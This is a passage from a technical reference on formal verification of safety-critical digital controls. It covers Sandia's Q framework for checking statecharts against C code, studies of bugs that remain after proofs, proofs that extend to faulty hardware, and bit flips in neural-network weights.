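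Together, these checks imply that two chips satisfying the same complete set of properties always give the same outputs for the same inputs. The reset property ensures that both chips start the same way. For any input that follows, some property determines the outputs until another property takes over, and so on. The engineer must separately prove that the real chip satisfies the properties.

An engineer can also list exceptions. In Punnoose's multiplier example, the upper half of the product may take any value until the calculation is almost done. These exceptions become part of the trusted base, because one that is too broad reintroduces the kind of gap the check is meant to find. The tool does not accept liveness properties directly, so the engineer has to replace "eventually" with a time interval and assume that the awaited event will happen within a fixed number of ticks.

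Punnoose reports using the method on two devices with well-defined specifications, a bus controller and an input/output unit, and on two without full requirements, an arithmetic accelerator and an interrupt controller. It found these gaps:

- Assertions did not check some outputs of an input module and a bus master.
- One set of assertions ignored the case of two "out-of-band" operations in a row.
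- An arithmetic unit changed its output if its inputs changed in the middle of a calculation.

The first two are gaps in the verification that could have hidden a bug in a chip. Punnoose does not say whether the added checks found one. The arithmetic unit is a different case, because its designers never intended it to be used that way. Its behaviour is harmless only if the surrounding circuit always holds the inputs steady, which someone has to prove and which may not be true in a damaged weapon.

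Punnoose also used the completed properties to recover an undocumented specification. This is useful for old designs, but a specification reconstructed from code may reproduce the design's mistakes, and the completeness check will not catch them. A person still has to compare the specification with the device's intended function, which is easier with a short list of operations than with thousands of lines of hardware code.

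### Where errors remain after a proof

Formal methods specialists often warn that once a proof has removed errors from the main design, the remaining errors are in the specification and in the unverified parts around the design. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested a similar claim in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research programs with machine-checked proofs. Each program keeps copies of data consistent across several servers.

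Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None were in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although the search lasted more than eight months and specifically included protocol bugs.

Some of the shim bugs were ordinary mistakes. Verdi's code erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between would lose data. Another bug was less clearly outside the proof, because it was in a function that Coq had generated from verified code. The function ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

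The specification errors are more relevant to weapon chips. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the requirement part of the property they were proving. In Chapar, a test program checked a condition that it had just established, so the check could never fail.

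Some tool errors were more serious. When IronFleet's underlying prover crashed, the build program reported success, even for a program with a plainly false assertion. The fault was in the code that read the prover's output, not in the prover's logic.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bugs reported over a year in four widely used distributed systems without proofs. Of these, 12 (about 2 percent) were in the protocols, 230 in data storage and 160 in management tools. The researchers warn against comparing bug counts, because these systems have far more features and users than the research prototypes. But the shares suggest that most of the errors did not "migrate". Those at the edges of the proof would have been there anyway, and the proof removed a small but difficult group of protocol errors. Specification errors are an exception, because a program with no formal specification cannot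 have them.

One argument for formal verification is that a verified component can fail only if a mistake in the code is hidden by a matching mistake in the specification or the tools. This is good protection if the mistakes are independent, which is less likely when someone has derived the specification from the code.

Evidence from cryptography, where engineers have used verified code for longer, is mostly consistent with this. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes HACL\*, a library with code in Firefox and Linux. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, the unverified lines, about 1 percent of the total, were the more common source of bugs. Developers also twice found errors in the formal specifications and had to change both code and proofs.

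Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library that his company develops. Symbolic Software (2026) responded by reporting three, two of them in a mathematical specification. *Verification Theatre*, a preprint by its researcher Kobeissi (2026), gives the fullest version of its case and lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the Signal messaging app. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, among them a wrong constant and a false proof. Even by Kobeissi's count, most of the faults were outside the verified part, but users would least expect the four inside it.

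The trusted base can also fail without any error in the specification. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes more than 105 million automated tests of lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requests. If a program requests the largest 64-bit number of bytes, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program can then write far past the end of the space it receives.

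One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that copied the file without compressing it would also satisfy this theorem. The project has other theorems about the compression format, but the example shows why Punnoose wanted an automatic check on what a set of properties leaves open. Fonseca and colleagues used a cruder version of this idea, a tool that disabled parts of the code at random and looked for changes that did not make the proof fail. It needed about 8,000 attempts on average to reproduce the duplicate-request problem in one of IronFleet's functions. GapFree Verification searches for such gaps systematically, but it requires engineers to write properties in a restricted form, and Punnoose reports using it only on fairly small hardware units.

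*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that engineers working on this Microsoft framework found many bugs while writing a specification and comparing it with the code, despite extensive earlier testing. They also found errors that were only in the specification, and others in the code that checking the specification could not have revealed.

A proof about a chip relies on fewer outside assumptions than a proof about a server program, because a chip usually has no operating system or network library and every input arrives through a known set of pins. The remaining assumptions include those about the netlist, the manufacturing process, and the physical conditions that can change what the circuit does. The specification can be wrong just as easily as in software, and engineers often have no full specification for a neural network.

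Another risk is that an organization facing a release deadline will respond to a failed proof by weakening the specification until the proof passes, instead of fixing the code (*After Cheap Discovery*, 2026). This is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement, so the article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code. Sandia sometimes proves the designer's intent when a requirement cannot be formalized, and that practice needs the same kind of review.

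## From state diagram to code: Sandia's Q framework

The theorems about the waveform generator concerned models, and Johnson-Freyd and colleagues left the link to real code for later. In 2017 Sandia began building tools to supply that link for software. *Q* (Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, called the Q framework. Engineers supply a state diagram, a list of requirements and a C program. The tools try to prove that the diagram meets the requirements and that the program does nothing the diagram forbids.

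Sandia's systems have parts that run on different clocks, so a requirement on the whole system has to hold whatever order the parts take their steps in. The tools also had to fit the way people already worked. Designers wrote requirements in Word and modelled them in Stateflow, a commercial statechart program, and software engineers wrote the C code by hand. TLA+ could not show that the code matched a model. Other groups had done this with proof assistants, but Pollard and colleagues lacked the time or staff, especially since a change to the code could break the proof.

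### Two restrictions on the diagram

Sandia's diagrams are a version of the statecharts that the computer scientist David Harel introduced, with two restrictions. An arrow may cross only one level of nesting at a time, and a signal exists only inside the box that creates it. Armstrong and colleagues called this version Q Charts in 2019.

The first restriction ensures that a proof about a simple chart still covers a more detailed one. Take the refined dishwasher, whose "pump on" state contains fill, wash and rinse. In an unrestricted statechart, someone could draw an arrow from "fill" straight to "door open". The outer chart has no arrow from "pump on" to "door open", so a proof about the outer chart would not cover this move. Under the restriction, the inner chart has to finish at the border of "pump on", and only an arrow that the outer chart already has can lead on from there. Q combines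 entering a state with the first move of its inner chart, staying in it with an inner move, and leaving it with the inner chart's last move. (It also allows abort arrows, which can leave from any inner state, but these too have to match an arrow of the outer chart.)

With a few restrictions of this kind, adding an inner chart is automatically a refinement, so engineers can reuse the proofs they already have (Morris, Snook and colleagues, *Formal verification and validation of run-to-completion style state charts using Event-B*, 2022). With ordinary statecharts, engineers cannot verify some properties until every inner state is in place, according to *Refinement of Statecharts with Run-to-Completion Semantics* (Laros, Snook and colleagues).

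An example in Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017), in *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, shows what the second restriction does. A box called "On" contains a gate and a card reader that run side by side. When the reader accepts a card, it sends the signal `unlock` and the gate opens. When someone pushes through, the gate closes and sends `reset`, which returns the reader to its starting state. The gate has two states and the reader three, which makes six combinations, but only three can occur:

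- gate closed, reader ready
- gate closed, reader reading
- gate open, reader accepting

The gate is therefore never open unless the reader has accepted a card. An engineer can establish this by looking only inside the box, because nothing outside can send `unlock`. If signals could cross the border, the engineer would have to check every other component too, and recheck them all whenever someone added a new one.

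Even with the restriction, an engineer using the 2017 version could draw two machines that each wait for the other's signal before sending their own, because a signal took effect in the same step that sent it. According to the slides, such circular causes are hard to detect in general. The gate chart also starts in its closed state whenever the power returns, even if the power failed while the gate was open. Whether a real gate closes by itself depends on the hardware.

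### Checking a coffee maker

Pollard and colleagues explain Q with a coffee maker. Its variable `brew` counts the ticks of the clock since brewing began.

| From | To | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Confirm | someone inserts a coin | none |
| Confirm | Brewing | the button is on "confirm" | `brew` becomes 0 |
| Confirm | Ready | the button is on "cancel" | none |
| Brewing | Brewing | `brew` < 2 | `brew` goes up by 1 |
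| Brewing | Confirm | the button is on "cancel" and `brew` < 2 | none |
| Brewing | Ready | `brew` = 2 | the coffee comes out and `brew` becomes 0 |

The engineer draws this in Stateflow and writes the requirements as formulas by hand. The safety requirement is that the machine must never go back to Confirm once the coffee is done:

`AG !(state = confirm & brew = 2)`

`AG` means "in every state on every path". The only way to break the rule would be to go from Brewing to Confirm when `brew` is 2, and the condition on that arrow prevents it.

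The second requirement is meant to say that a customer who inserts a coin eventually gets coffee:

`coin -> EF (state = ready)`

`EF` means "on some path, now or later", so the formula is much weaker than the English. NuSMV, the model checker that Hulin and Hu used on their memory, checks it in the initial state, where the machine is already Ready, so the formula holds even if the machine never brews anything. Adding `AG` in front would extend the check to every reachable state, but cancelling after inserting a coin would still satisfy the formula, and so would a machine that could return to Ready but never did. This is only a teaching example, but the waveform generator's liveness theorem was too weak in a similar way.

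Before NuSMV can check a chart, Q flattens it into one machine without nesting or parallel parts. This causes state explosion. Pollard and colleagues report trouble with as few as three or four parallel parts, and NuSMV input files of many gigabytes. They accepted the larger state space because flattening is simple, which makes the translator easier to trust.

For large models, the team split the system by hand. An engineer might prove that the coffee maker is safe if coins arrive one at a time, then prove separately that the payment system delivers them that way. Someone has to keep track of these assumptions, a task the team hoped to automate.

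If a property fails, Q turns NuSMV's counterexample into a Stateflow test so the designer can replay the failure in a familiar program. Q also matches results to numbered requirements and reports the status of each one in the original Word document.

### Strengthening a guard

A condition on an arrow is called a guard. Suppose the designer adds a cup sensor to the coffee maker so that brewing can start only if a cup is in place. The arrow from Confirm to Brewing now requires "confirm" and `cup = true`, and a new action lets the customer put down or remove a cup.

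Morris and colleagues give the rules for such a change in Event-B, a relative of the B method that AWE used. Whenever the new arrow is possible, the old one must have been possible too, which holds because "confirm and cup" implies "confirm". The new arrow must have the same effect on the old variables, and it still sets `brew` to 0. A new action must leave the old variables alone, and moving a cup changes only `cup`. The new machine therefore refines the old one, and the safety requirement still holds without another check.

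If someone deletes "`brew` < 2" from the arrow from Brewing back to Confirm, the proof fails, because the first rule requires "cancel" to imply "cancel and `brew` < 2", which is false when `brew` is 2. The proof should fail, because a customer could insert a coin, confirm, wait two ticks and cancel, leaving the machine in Confirm with the coffee done.

Refinement preserves old properties, but a new requirement needs its own check on the new chart. The designer presumably wants the machine never to brew without a cup. The check for this would fail because a customer can put down a cup, confirm and take the cup away again, so the designer would have to add something like an abort arrow.

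Morris and colleagues also found that strengthening a guard can break refinement in the kind of statechart engineers prefer. In these charts, each outside event sets off a run of transitions, and the chart responds to the next event only when the run has ended. Ending a run has its own guard, which is that no other transition is possible. If the cup is missing, the new coffee maker ends its run in Confirm, where the old one would have gone on to brew, so the new machine has a run that the old one does not.

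They solve this by letting an abstract chart finish a run early at random, so that stopping in Confirm is already permitted. Once the designer has added all the conditions to a transition, the translation tool can mark it as final and rule out early finishes while that transition is possible. Until then, nobody can prove that the machine responds to an event. Q avoids the problem by letting its charts stutter, as the waveform generator's models could.

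### Carrying the property down to C

The C program is a separate piece of work, which a software engineer wrote without Q. To connect it to the chart, Q turns the chart's arrows into contracts for the C functions. A contract states what must be true when a function starts and what must be true when it returns. For a function that handles a "cancel" during brewing, a simplified contract might look like this:

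```
/*@ requires state == BREWING && 0 <= brew <= 2;
    behavior go_back:
      assumes brew < 2;
      ensures state == CONFIRM && brew == \old(brew);
    behavior finished:
      assumes brew == 2;
      ensures state == READY && brew == 0;
    complete behaviors; */
void cancel_pressed(void) {
    if (brew < 2) state = CONFIRM;
    else { state = READY; brew = 0; }
}
```

The contract is a comment, so it has no effect on the running program. Frama-C, an open-source tool for analysing C, works backwards through the function to find what must be true at the start for each `ensures` line to hold at the end, then uses automatic provers to check those conditions. If the programmer had written `brew <= 2`, the function would go back to Confirm with the coffee done, the proof of `finished` would fail, and the engineer would find the bug. The last line of the contract requires the listed cases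 to cover every possible starting state.

The engineer supplies a map that pairs the chart's states and variables with the program's. The map is part of the trusted base, although a wrong pairing would usually make some proof fail.

Hardware inputs are harder to handle because a button can change at any moment, so its value when a function returns may differ from the value the function read. For the proof, Q keeps a numbered log of every value read from the hardware. The log is what Frama-C calls ghost state and exists only in the contracts. Programmers have to put each hardware access in its own function, and Frama-C assumes that function's contract is correct. Pollard and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in these contracts would be a specification bug.

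C is also ambiguous in places. If a program calls `sum(foo(), bar())` and both inner functions print something, C does not specify which prints first. Q uses part of the CompCert compiler to rewrite the program in a simpler form of C that fixes the order. The proof covers the order CompCert chose, so the final program should be compiled with CompCert too.

### What "sound" means

Pollard and colleagues call Q sound, meaning that if every check passes, the C program can produce only sequences of outside events that the chart allows. Any safety property of the chart therefore also holds for the program. Q may still fail to prove some correct programs.

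The argument starts with the program and the chart in matching states. Each contract shows that when the program takes a step visible from outside, the chart can take the same step, and that the two end up in matching states again. The program may take any number of invisible steps in between, which is why the relation is called a weak simulation. Repeating the argument covers runs of any length. The contracts apply only to functions that return, so a function stuck in a loop would satisfy its contract. *Building Automated Proofs of Refinement Between State Machines and C* (Pollard, 2024) explains that Sandia's programs wait for messages in one endless loop and that the functions that handle the messages contain no loops.

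The argument covers only safety properties. NuSMV can check that a chart eventually responds, but extending that result to the C code would require assumptions about how often each part gets to run, and Pollard and colleagues left this to future work. At the level of code, Q therefore addresses the "never" half of the always/never requirements and leaves most of the "always" half to testing.

The soundness argument is also mostly on paper. The team used Coq to define what its charts mean and to prove theorems about them, for example that a chart must leave a state when its outer machine can, rather than continue inside it. Slides for the 2022 talk by Pollard and colleagues list as an open question whether Q implements this definition correctly. In June 2024 Pollard still wanted a formal proof of the refinement step.

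Hardware has had less attention. In 2017 Armstrong and colleagues thought the same steps would work "in principle" for a hardware description, with a commercial checker in place of Frama-C. Their 2019 diagram of Q has arrows to Coq, NuSMV, Frama-C and hardware tools, but the 2022 paper documents only the routes through NuSMV and Frama-C. In 2023 Morris Wright and colleagues described the chain of refinements for a controller's peripheral circuits as "yet unwritten". Engineers were translating those specifications into assertions by hand, much as Michnovicz had done.

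### The workflow of 2019

In October 2017, engineers did all the steps from chart to C by hand. They worked out how the chart's logic corresponded to the program's, defined a relation between the two, rewrote the flattened chart in terms of C variables, and checked the result with Frama-C. During fiscal year 2019, they assembled these steps into a workflow that checks state machines and C code exhaustively against always/never properties. *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, a report by Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues published in December 2023, describes the workflow.

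Mayo and colleagues used example models and code, some of which deliberately violated the properties, and verification failed on those as expected. This test is useful because a broken tool chain that approved everything, as the build program for IronFleet did, would still give the right result on correct examples. But people usually plant errors they already know how to express, so the test is weaker evidence about errors that nobody anticipated.

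By 2022 about ten people were using Q on several embedded systems at Sandia. Pollard and colleagues do not name the systems or give figures for hours spent or bugs found. Pollard's 2024 talk suggests that the work was still far from automatic. Most of the effort went into generating the logical questions and interpreting the answers, and the tools had trouble with floating-point numbers and operations on single bits.

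### One Q.E.D.

Sandia's goal is "One Q.E.D.", a single proof that runs from the specification through the C code and the binary to the hardware. The team took the idea partly from DeepSpec, an academic project that had extended Coq proofs down to assembly code.

| Link | How engineers establish it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements to chart and formulas | An analyst translates by hand | Any proof |
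| System chart to component chart | NuSMV and MC3, a Sandia model checker | Tools to show that the system specification is consistent with itself |
| Component chart to C | Q and Frama-C | Liveness, and a machine-checked proof of the method |
| C to binary | CompCert | Proofs for the linker, preprocessor and C library |
| Binary to hardware | Checks of a RISC-V processor and its bus against their specifications | A chain of refinements for the peripheral circuits |

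Even if engineers filled every gap in the last column, they would have five results from different tools, not one theorem. If Frama-C and CompCert interpreted some C code differently, both could succeed and the binary could still violate the chart. Sandia has another method that avoids this problem. Morris Wright and colleagues write that, for some firmware, analysts specify the component in Coq and use the Verified Software Toolchain, which other researchers proved sound against CompCert's own definition of C. This gives a stronger guarantee but takes much more manual work. Pollard and colleagues planned to have Q generate its proof conditions for that toolchain too, which could combine some of the advantages of both methods.

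For the first link, Smith's *Synthesis of Correct Digital Controller Models from Specifications by Model Transformation* proposes generating the controller model from a formal specification. Designers would no longer draw a chart and then check it, but someone would still have to write the specification.

The devices' small size makes the goal more realistic than it would be for most computers. Armstrong's *Formal Methods in PSAAP IV*, a briefing for the 2023 call for university research, describes a typical system as a processor running at 5 to 10 megahertz with megabytes of memory and about 100 kilobytes of stored program. Sandia designs the processor and peripherals and makes the chips in its own factory, so it can inspect every layer. The call still asked for help with almost every link in the table. It also warned that engineers will alter automatically generated code to make it smaller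 or faster, so any method must be able to repair a proof after such changes.

In December 2023 staff from Sandia, Los Alamos, Livermore and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory met in Santa Fe to compare their work. *The First Tri-Lab Workshop on Formal Verification* (Pollard, Aytac and colleagues, 2024) describes the weapons laboratories' capabilities and research needs, so the remaining links were by then a shared research agenda. Outsiders can test only part of Sandia's contribution. Sandia's *Digital Foundations & Mathematics* page, last updated in April 2025, lists MC3 among the team's open-source software but not Q, although Pollard had said ten months earlier that a release was in progress.

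## Fire, radiation and broken parts: proofs about faulty hardware

Even a single proof from the written requirements to the hardware would depend on the hardware working as designed. Sandia National Laboratories said in 2011 that formal models of a circuit were accurate only while the circuit behaved digitally and its inputs stayed in their expected range. Fire, radiation or impact can violate both conditions, and engineers call the resulting behaviour out-of-nominal. Strong links and weak links are a weapon's main protection in an accident, but Armstrong and colleagues also wanted the digital controls to fail safely.

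### A broken part as a part that may do anything

Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2016), in *Leveraging Abstraction to Establish Out-of-Nominal Safety Properties*, proposed a way to extend proofs to faulty hardware. They replace the failed part in the model with one that may output anything at any moment. Since its possible outputs include the correct ones, the loosened model can do everything the working device does. The loosened model is therefore an over-approximation of the working device, and the working device is a refinement of it. A safety property proved for the loosened model holds whether the part is working, stuck, failing intermittently or giving the most harmful output at the worst moment.

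To make large proofs feasible, model checkers often start with most of a design free to do anything, and restore detail only when they find a violation that the real design could not produce. If the proof succeeds while a gate is still free, the proved property does not depend on that gate. Mayo (2017), in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World*, points out that the designer learns this without extra work.

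Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette tried the idea on a turnstile with three variables, for the lock, the coin and the push. They used TLA+'s model checker to confirm that the working turnstile refines the faulty one, and that each model meets the safety requirements that apply to it.

### Two sensors on a door

Suppose a simpler dishwasher has no door lock and relies on two sensors, A and B, which each read 1 when the door is closed. The pump runs only if someone has asked for a wash and both sensors read 1. The machine has two requirements:

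- The pump is never on while the door is open.
- If the door is closed and someone has asked for a wash, the pump runs.

To model a failure of B, the engineer changes one line:

```
sensor_a := door_closed;
sensor_b := {0, 1};
pump     := wash & sensor_a & sensor_b;
```

The braces tell the checker to consider both values on every tick. In the working machine, that line would be `sensor_b := door_closed`. When someone has asked for a wash, there are four cases:

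| Door | A (working) | B (failed) | Pump, if both sensors must read 1 | Pump, if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| open | 0 | 1 | off | on |
| closed | 1 | 0 | off | on |
| closed | 1 | 1 | on | on |

The "never" requirement still holds, because sensor A keeps the pump off whenever the door is open. The other requirement fails, because sensor B can stop a wash with the door closed. If either sensor alone could start the pump, the "never" requirement would fail and the other would hold.

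No other rule for combining two sensors can meet both requirements. If A reads 0 and B reads 1, the door may be open with B broken or closed with A broken, and the readings are the same in both cases. The controller needs a third sensor and a majority vote, so that the two working sensors always outvote the broken one.

Voting among three sensors makes a failure less likely to prevent a wash than requiring two sensors to agree, but it makes the pump more likely to run with the door open, so "always" and "never" conflict here too. Suppose each sensor has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, always in the most harmful way. With two sensors that must agree, the pump can run with the door open only if both fail, a chance of one in a million. With the vote, any two failures among the three are enough, so the chance rises to about three in a million. The chance that a failure prevents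 a wash falls from about two in a thousand to about three in a million.

The gate that combines the readings is also a weak point in both designs. If a fault lets that gate output anything, the pump can start with the door open whatever the sensors read. An engineer can replace the gate with two switches in series on the pump's power line, each controlled by its own sensor. Then no single failed sensor or switch can start the pump while the door is open. The safety switches in a weapon use the same arrangement.

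### Nominal and fail-safe requirements

Whether the two-sensor machine is good enough depends on what it must do when it is broken. Mayo separates nominal requirements, which apply when everything works, from fail-safe requirements, which apply even when something has failed. He assumes that the fail-safe requirements are weaker, for example a subset of the nominal ones. If only the rule about the open door has to hold after a failure, two sensors are enough. The Walske criteria divide the requirements in a similar way, since a weapon in a fire has to be safe but need not be reliable.

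The engineer must then prove that the working design meets the nominal requirements and that the loosened design meets the fail-safe ones. The method suits the "never" half of the always/never requirements. A failed part that may do anything may also do nothing, so the method cannot prove a liveness property that depends on that part.

Some requirements do not fit this scheme. A weak link must stop working in a fire but work the rest of the time, so the fire requirement is not a weaker version of a nominal one. Mayo sets aside fail-safe requirements that apply only to out-of-nominal behaviour.

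### From a damaged circuit to a flipped bit

If every gate in a chip can output anything, so can the chip, and almost no useful proof is possible. Engineers therefore have to know which parts an accident affects. Mayo says they must also model the physical process to check that it matches the assumed fault. If an overheated sensor B shorts out a power supply that it shares with A, a model in which only B can output arbitrary values does not describe the accident.

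Sandia does this with Xyce, an open-source circuit simulator that calculates voltages and currents, whereas a logic model has only 0s and 1s. In the method Armstrong and colleagues described in 2017, the engineer simulates the damaged part of the circuit in Xyce and the rest as ordinary digital logic. The simulation produces what they call a digital imprint, such as a pattern of flipped bits. The engineer adds this imprint to the formal model and checks whether the safety property still holds.

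Smith, Armstrong and colleagues built a prototype of the simulation step, described in *Digital/Analog Cosimulation using CocoTB and Xyce* (2018). The prototype joins Xyce to a VHDL simulator and a library for writing hardware tests in Python. They tried it on an open-source encryption circuit and called it a proof of concept.

Each simulation covers one dose of radiation at one place and one moment, so this step, like testing, covers only the cases someone tried. An engineer can compensate by making the model allow more faults than the simulation showed. For example, if simulated radiation flipped two bits of a register, the model can allow any bit of that register to change. The proof then covers many cases that nobody simulated, as long as the simulations identified the right register.

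Some physical effects are not bit flips. Mayo cites Buridan's principle, which Lamport described in 1984. It implies that no device can be guaranteed to turn a continuously varying input into a yes-or-no decision by a fixed time. A sensor's voltage may hover between 0 and 1, and one gate may read it as 0 while another reads it as 1. The dishwasher model misses this because it gives sensor B a single value that every gate reads. To cover it, the engineer would have to give each gate its own unconstrained reading of B.

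A proof can sometimes account for this indecision. Mayo describes a thermostat that checks an object's temperature at regular intervals and adds a pulse of heat if the temperature is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 degrees above the surroundings, a full pulse adds 10 degrees, and the object loses a tenth of its excess heat between checks. Within 1 degree of the threshold, the device may deliver any fraction of a pulse.

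The coldest case is an object at 49 degrees that gets no pulse and cools to 44.1. The hottest is one at 51 degrees that gets a full pulse and reaches 61. An object that starts between 44.1 and 61 degrees therefore stays in that range. Mayo's slides include a proof of the general version in Coq. The argument works because any amount of heat between none and a full pulse is acceptable near the threshold, whereas a half-strength arming signal might not be harmless.

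### Failures outside the model

A loosened part still has the same connections as before, but a fire can create new ones. If melted insulation lets the pump's power line touch a live wire, the current bypasses both switches and starts the pump, even though the proof about the switches is still true. An engineer can add this short circuit to the model, but has to think of it first. A weapon's exclusion region physically keeps stray electricity out, whatever has happened to the wiring outside.

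A proof that covers one failed part also does not cover two. A device with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 sets of three. Safety engineers can use model checkers to find the smallest sets of failures that cause a hazard. For the dishwasher with two switches in series, each of these sets has two parts. However, a fire that reaches one door sensor will probably reach the other, so the one-in-a-million figure, which assumes independent failures, does not apply in a fire.

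Engineers may instead list specific failures. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (2025) covers the controller of the Princess Marijke locks, a Dutch canal complex with a flood barrier. The specification includes lights that show the wrong signal, motors that fail and gates that get stuck. Assuming that a broken gate can only get stuck allows stronger proofs than assuming it may do anything, but those proofs do not cover a gate that opens by itself.

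Neither approach covers an environment that nobody considered. Mayo gives physical attacks as an example of something a model may leave out.

### Are designs built for analysis sturdier?

*Design for validation*, a paper about flight-control computers, argued that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design a system to suit it. In *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints*, Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015) of Sandia suggested that such designs also withstand failures that nobody foresaw, regardless of when, or even whether, anyone verifies them. They compared these systems to living things, which adaptation and selection have made stable without any verification.

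Some of their evidence comes from software. The SMACCMPilot project wrote a drone's control software in Ivory, a restricted language that enforces basic memory safety, and the software was labeled "unhackable" after teams of testers had attacked it extensively. They also cite a 2009 survey by Woodcock and colleagues as evidence that starting from a formal model reduces faults even if nobody verifies anything afterwards. Random testing found no errors in the core of the CompCert compiler. The testing also suggested that LLVM, a compiler project that received some formal analysis only after it was written, was no more robust than other compilers.

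None of these examples involves broken hardware. The drone's resistance to attack may follow directly from Ivory's guarantee of memory safety, because many attacks exploit memory errors. Teams that write formal models may also be more careful in other ways. The distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined are evidence against a broad version of the hypothesis, because they still had bugs in the unverified code around the proved part.

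The evidence about hardware faults comes from Boolean networks, simplified models of logic circuits in which each node is 0 or 1 and its next value depends on the nodes connected to it. Sandia's researchers generated random 20-node networks and kept those that correctly added two 1-bit numbers. They ran each network for 20 steps with a 1 percent chance of error each time a node updated, which gives about four errors per run.

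In the example Sandia published in 2011, a network with an average of 1.5 inputs per node got an average of 0.10 of its two output bits wrong. A network with 2.5 inputs per node got 0.73 wrong, not much better than the one wrong bit expected from guessing. A simple calculation suggests why. If each node's rule is random, changing one input changes the node's output about half the time. In the sparser network, a wrong bit feeds 1.5 nodes on average, so it causes about 0.75 wrong bits at the next step and errors tend to die out. In the denser network, it causes about 1.25, and errors spread.

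Mayo and colleagues confirmed the difference with NuSMV by checking every possible single error. Only errors in the last 5 of the 20 steps could corrupt the result in the sparser network, while an error at any step could in the denser one. In later work on the turnstile, they found the same pattern in the logic that calculates "no coin and locked". The sparser version tolerated any single flip in its first 15 tiers, but a single flip in the first tier could corrupt the denser version.

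These results show that sparse circuits can tolerate errors, but do not show that verified circuits are sparse or tolerate errors. The dishwasher from the start of this reference is a counterexample. Its proof relies on the lock being on whenever the pump runs. If radiation switches the lock off during a wash, the rules allow the user to open the door. Adding "and pump is off" to the rule for opening the door would prevent this. But that condition is redundant when the hardware works correctly, so a designer or a synthesis tool that simplifies the logic could remove it without invalidating the proof.

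Sandia's own 2011 slides give another reason for doubt, which is that systems adapted to withstand one set of disturbances, such as electrical grids that suffer blackouts, become more fragile to others. A design that absorbs bit flips may therefore do no better, or even worse, in a fire that nobody modelled. In 2015 Mayo and colleagues said they looked forward to more data on real systems, but Armstrong and colleagues were still citing the same drone and compilers in 2019. The hypothesis is plausible but largely untested.

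### Corrupted weights in a neural network

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in the device's memory. Radiation or a faulty memory cell can change them. The fault model for the door sensors applies directly to weights, so an analyst can allow one weight to take any value and check which requirements still hold.

For most networks, few guarantees survive a fault that can set a weight to any value. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. If an input is 0.5 and its weight can be anything, their product can be anything, and so can the sum. If the fault is in the last layer, a network that calculates a steering angle could output any angle, and a network that chooses the category with the highest score could wrongly choose or reject the category that the weight affects.

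The door requirement still held because the pump's logic does not use sensor B when A reads 0. In a weighted sum, a weight has no effect only when its input is exactly zero, as when the ReLU unit that supplies the input is off. A proof that lets one weight take any value can therefore succeed for situations where that unit is off, but it usually fails for the rest.

A single flipped bit is a narrower fault, and its effect depends on how the device stores the weight. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes the value by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The Boolean-network rule about connections does not capture this, because when units add up their inputs, the size of an error matters as well as the number of units it reaches.

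Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a bit flip, because a single flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, or 1.28 if each step is worth 0.01. If the designer also caps every unit's output at 6, a flipped weight in the last layer can move the network's output by at most 1.28 × 6 = 7.68. Any limit that the original network meets by a margin of more than 7.68 therefore still holds after any such flip. The effect of a flip in an earlier layer is harder to bound, because later weights can magnify the error.

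Without a bound like this, the engineer has to check each corrupted network separately. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 8 million possible single flips and about 32 trillion pairs. Injecting faults at random is quicker but can miss rare failures. If 10,000 random single flips cause no failure, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 flips are harmful, which could still be about 2,400 of the 8 million.

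The device can also check for damage before it uses the network. Weights normally stay fixed after training, so a small controller can test them against a stored checksum, and engineers can verify that controller like any other state machine. This would catch most changes in memory but not errors in arithmetic. Mayo writes that error-correcting memory in supercomputers is largely effective but does not protect data while a processor is transforming it. He expected low-voltage processors and accelerators to make more arithmetic errors.

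His remedy for physics simulations relies on the equations being smooth, which lets a program detect and repair a value that does not fit its surroundings. Adjacent weights in a trained network usually have no such relationship, so a corrupted weight is harder to detect from its neighbours.

Sandia National Laboratories also lists fault-tolerant designs and analog in-memory accelerators among its work on computing for extreme environments. Such accelerators typically store each weight as an electrical property such as resistance, so heat may shift many weights slightly instead of flipping one bit. A proof would model this fault better by allowing every weight a range of values than by allowing one weight to take any value, but the safety margin would have to cover all the shifts at once.

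## Compilers: CompCert for control code and deep-learning compilers for neural networks

Radiation can corrupt a program after engineers have loaded it into a device. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can corrupt it before then. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give this C function as an example:

```
int foo (void) {
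    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

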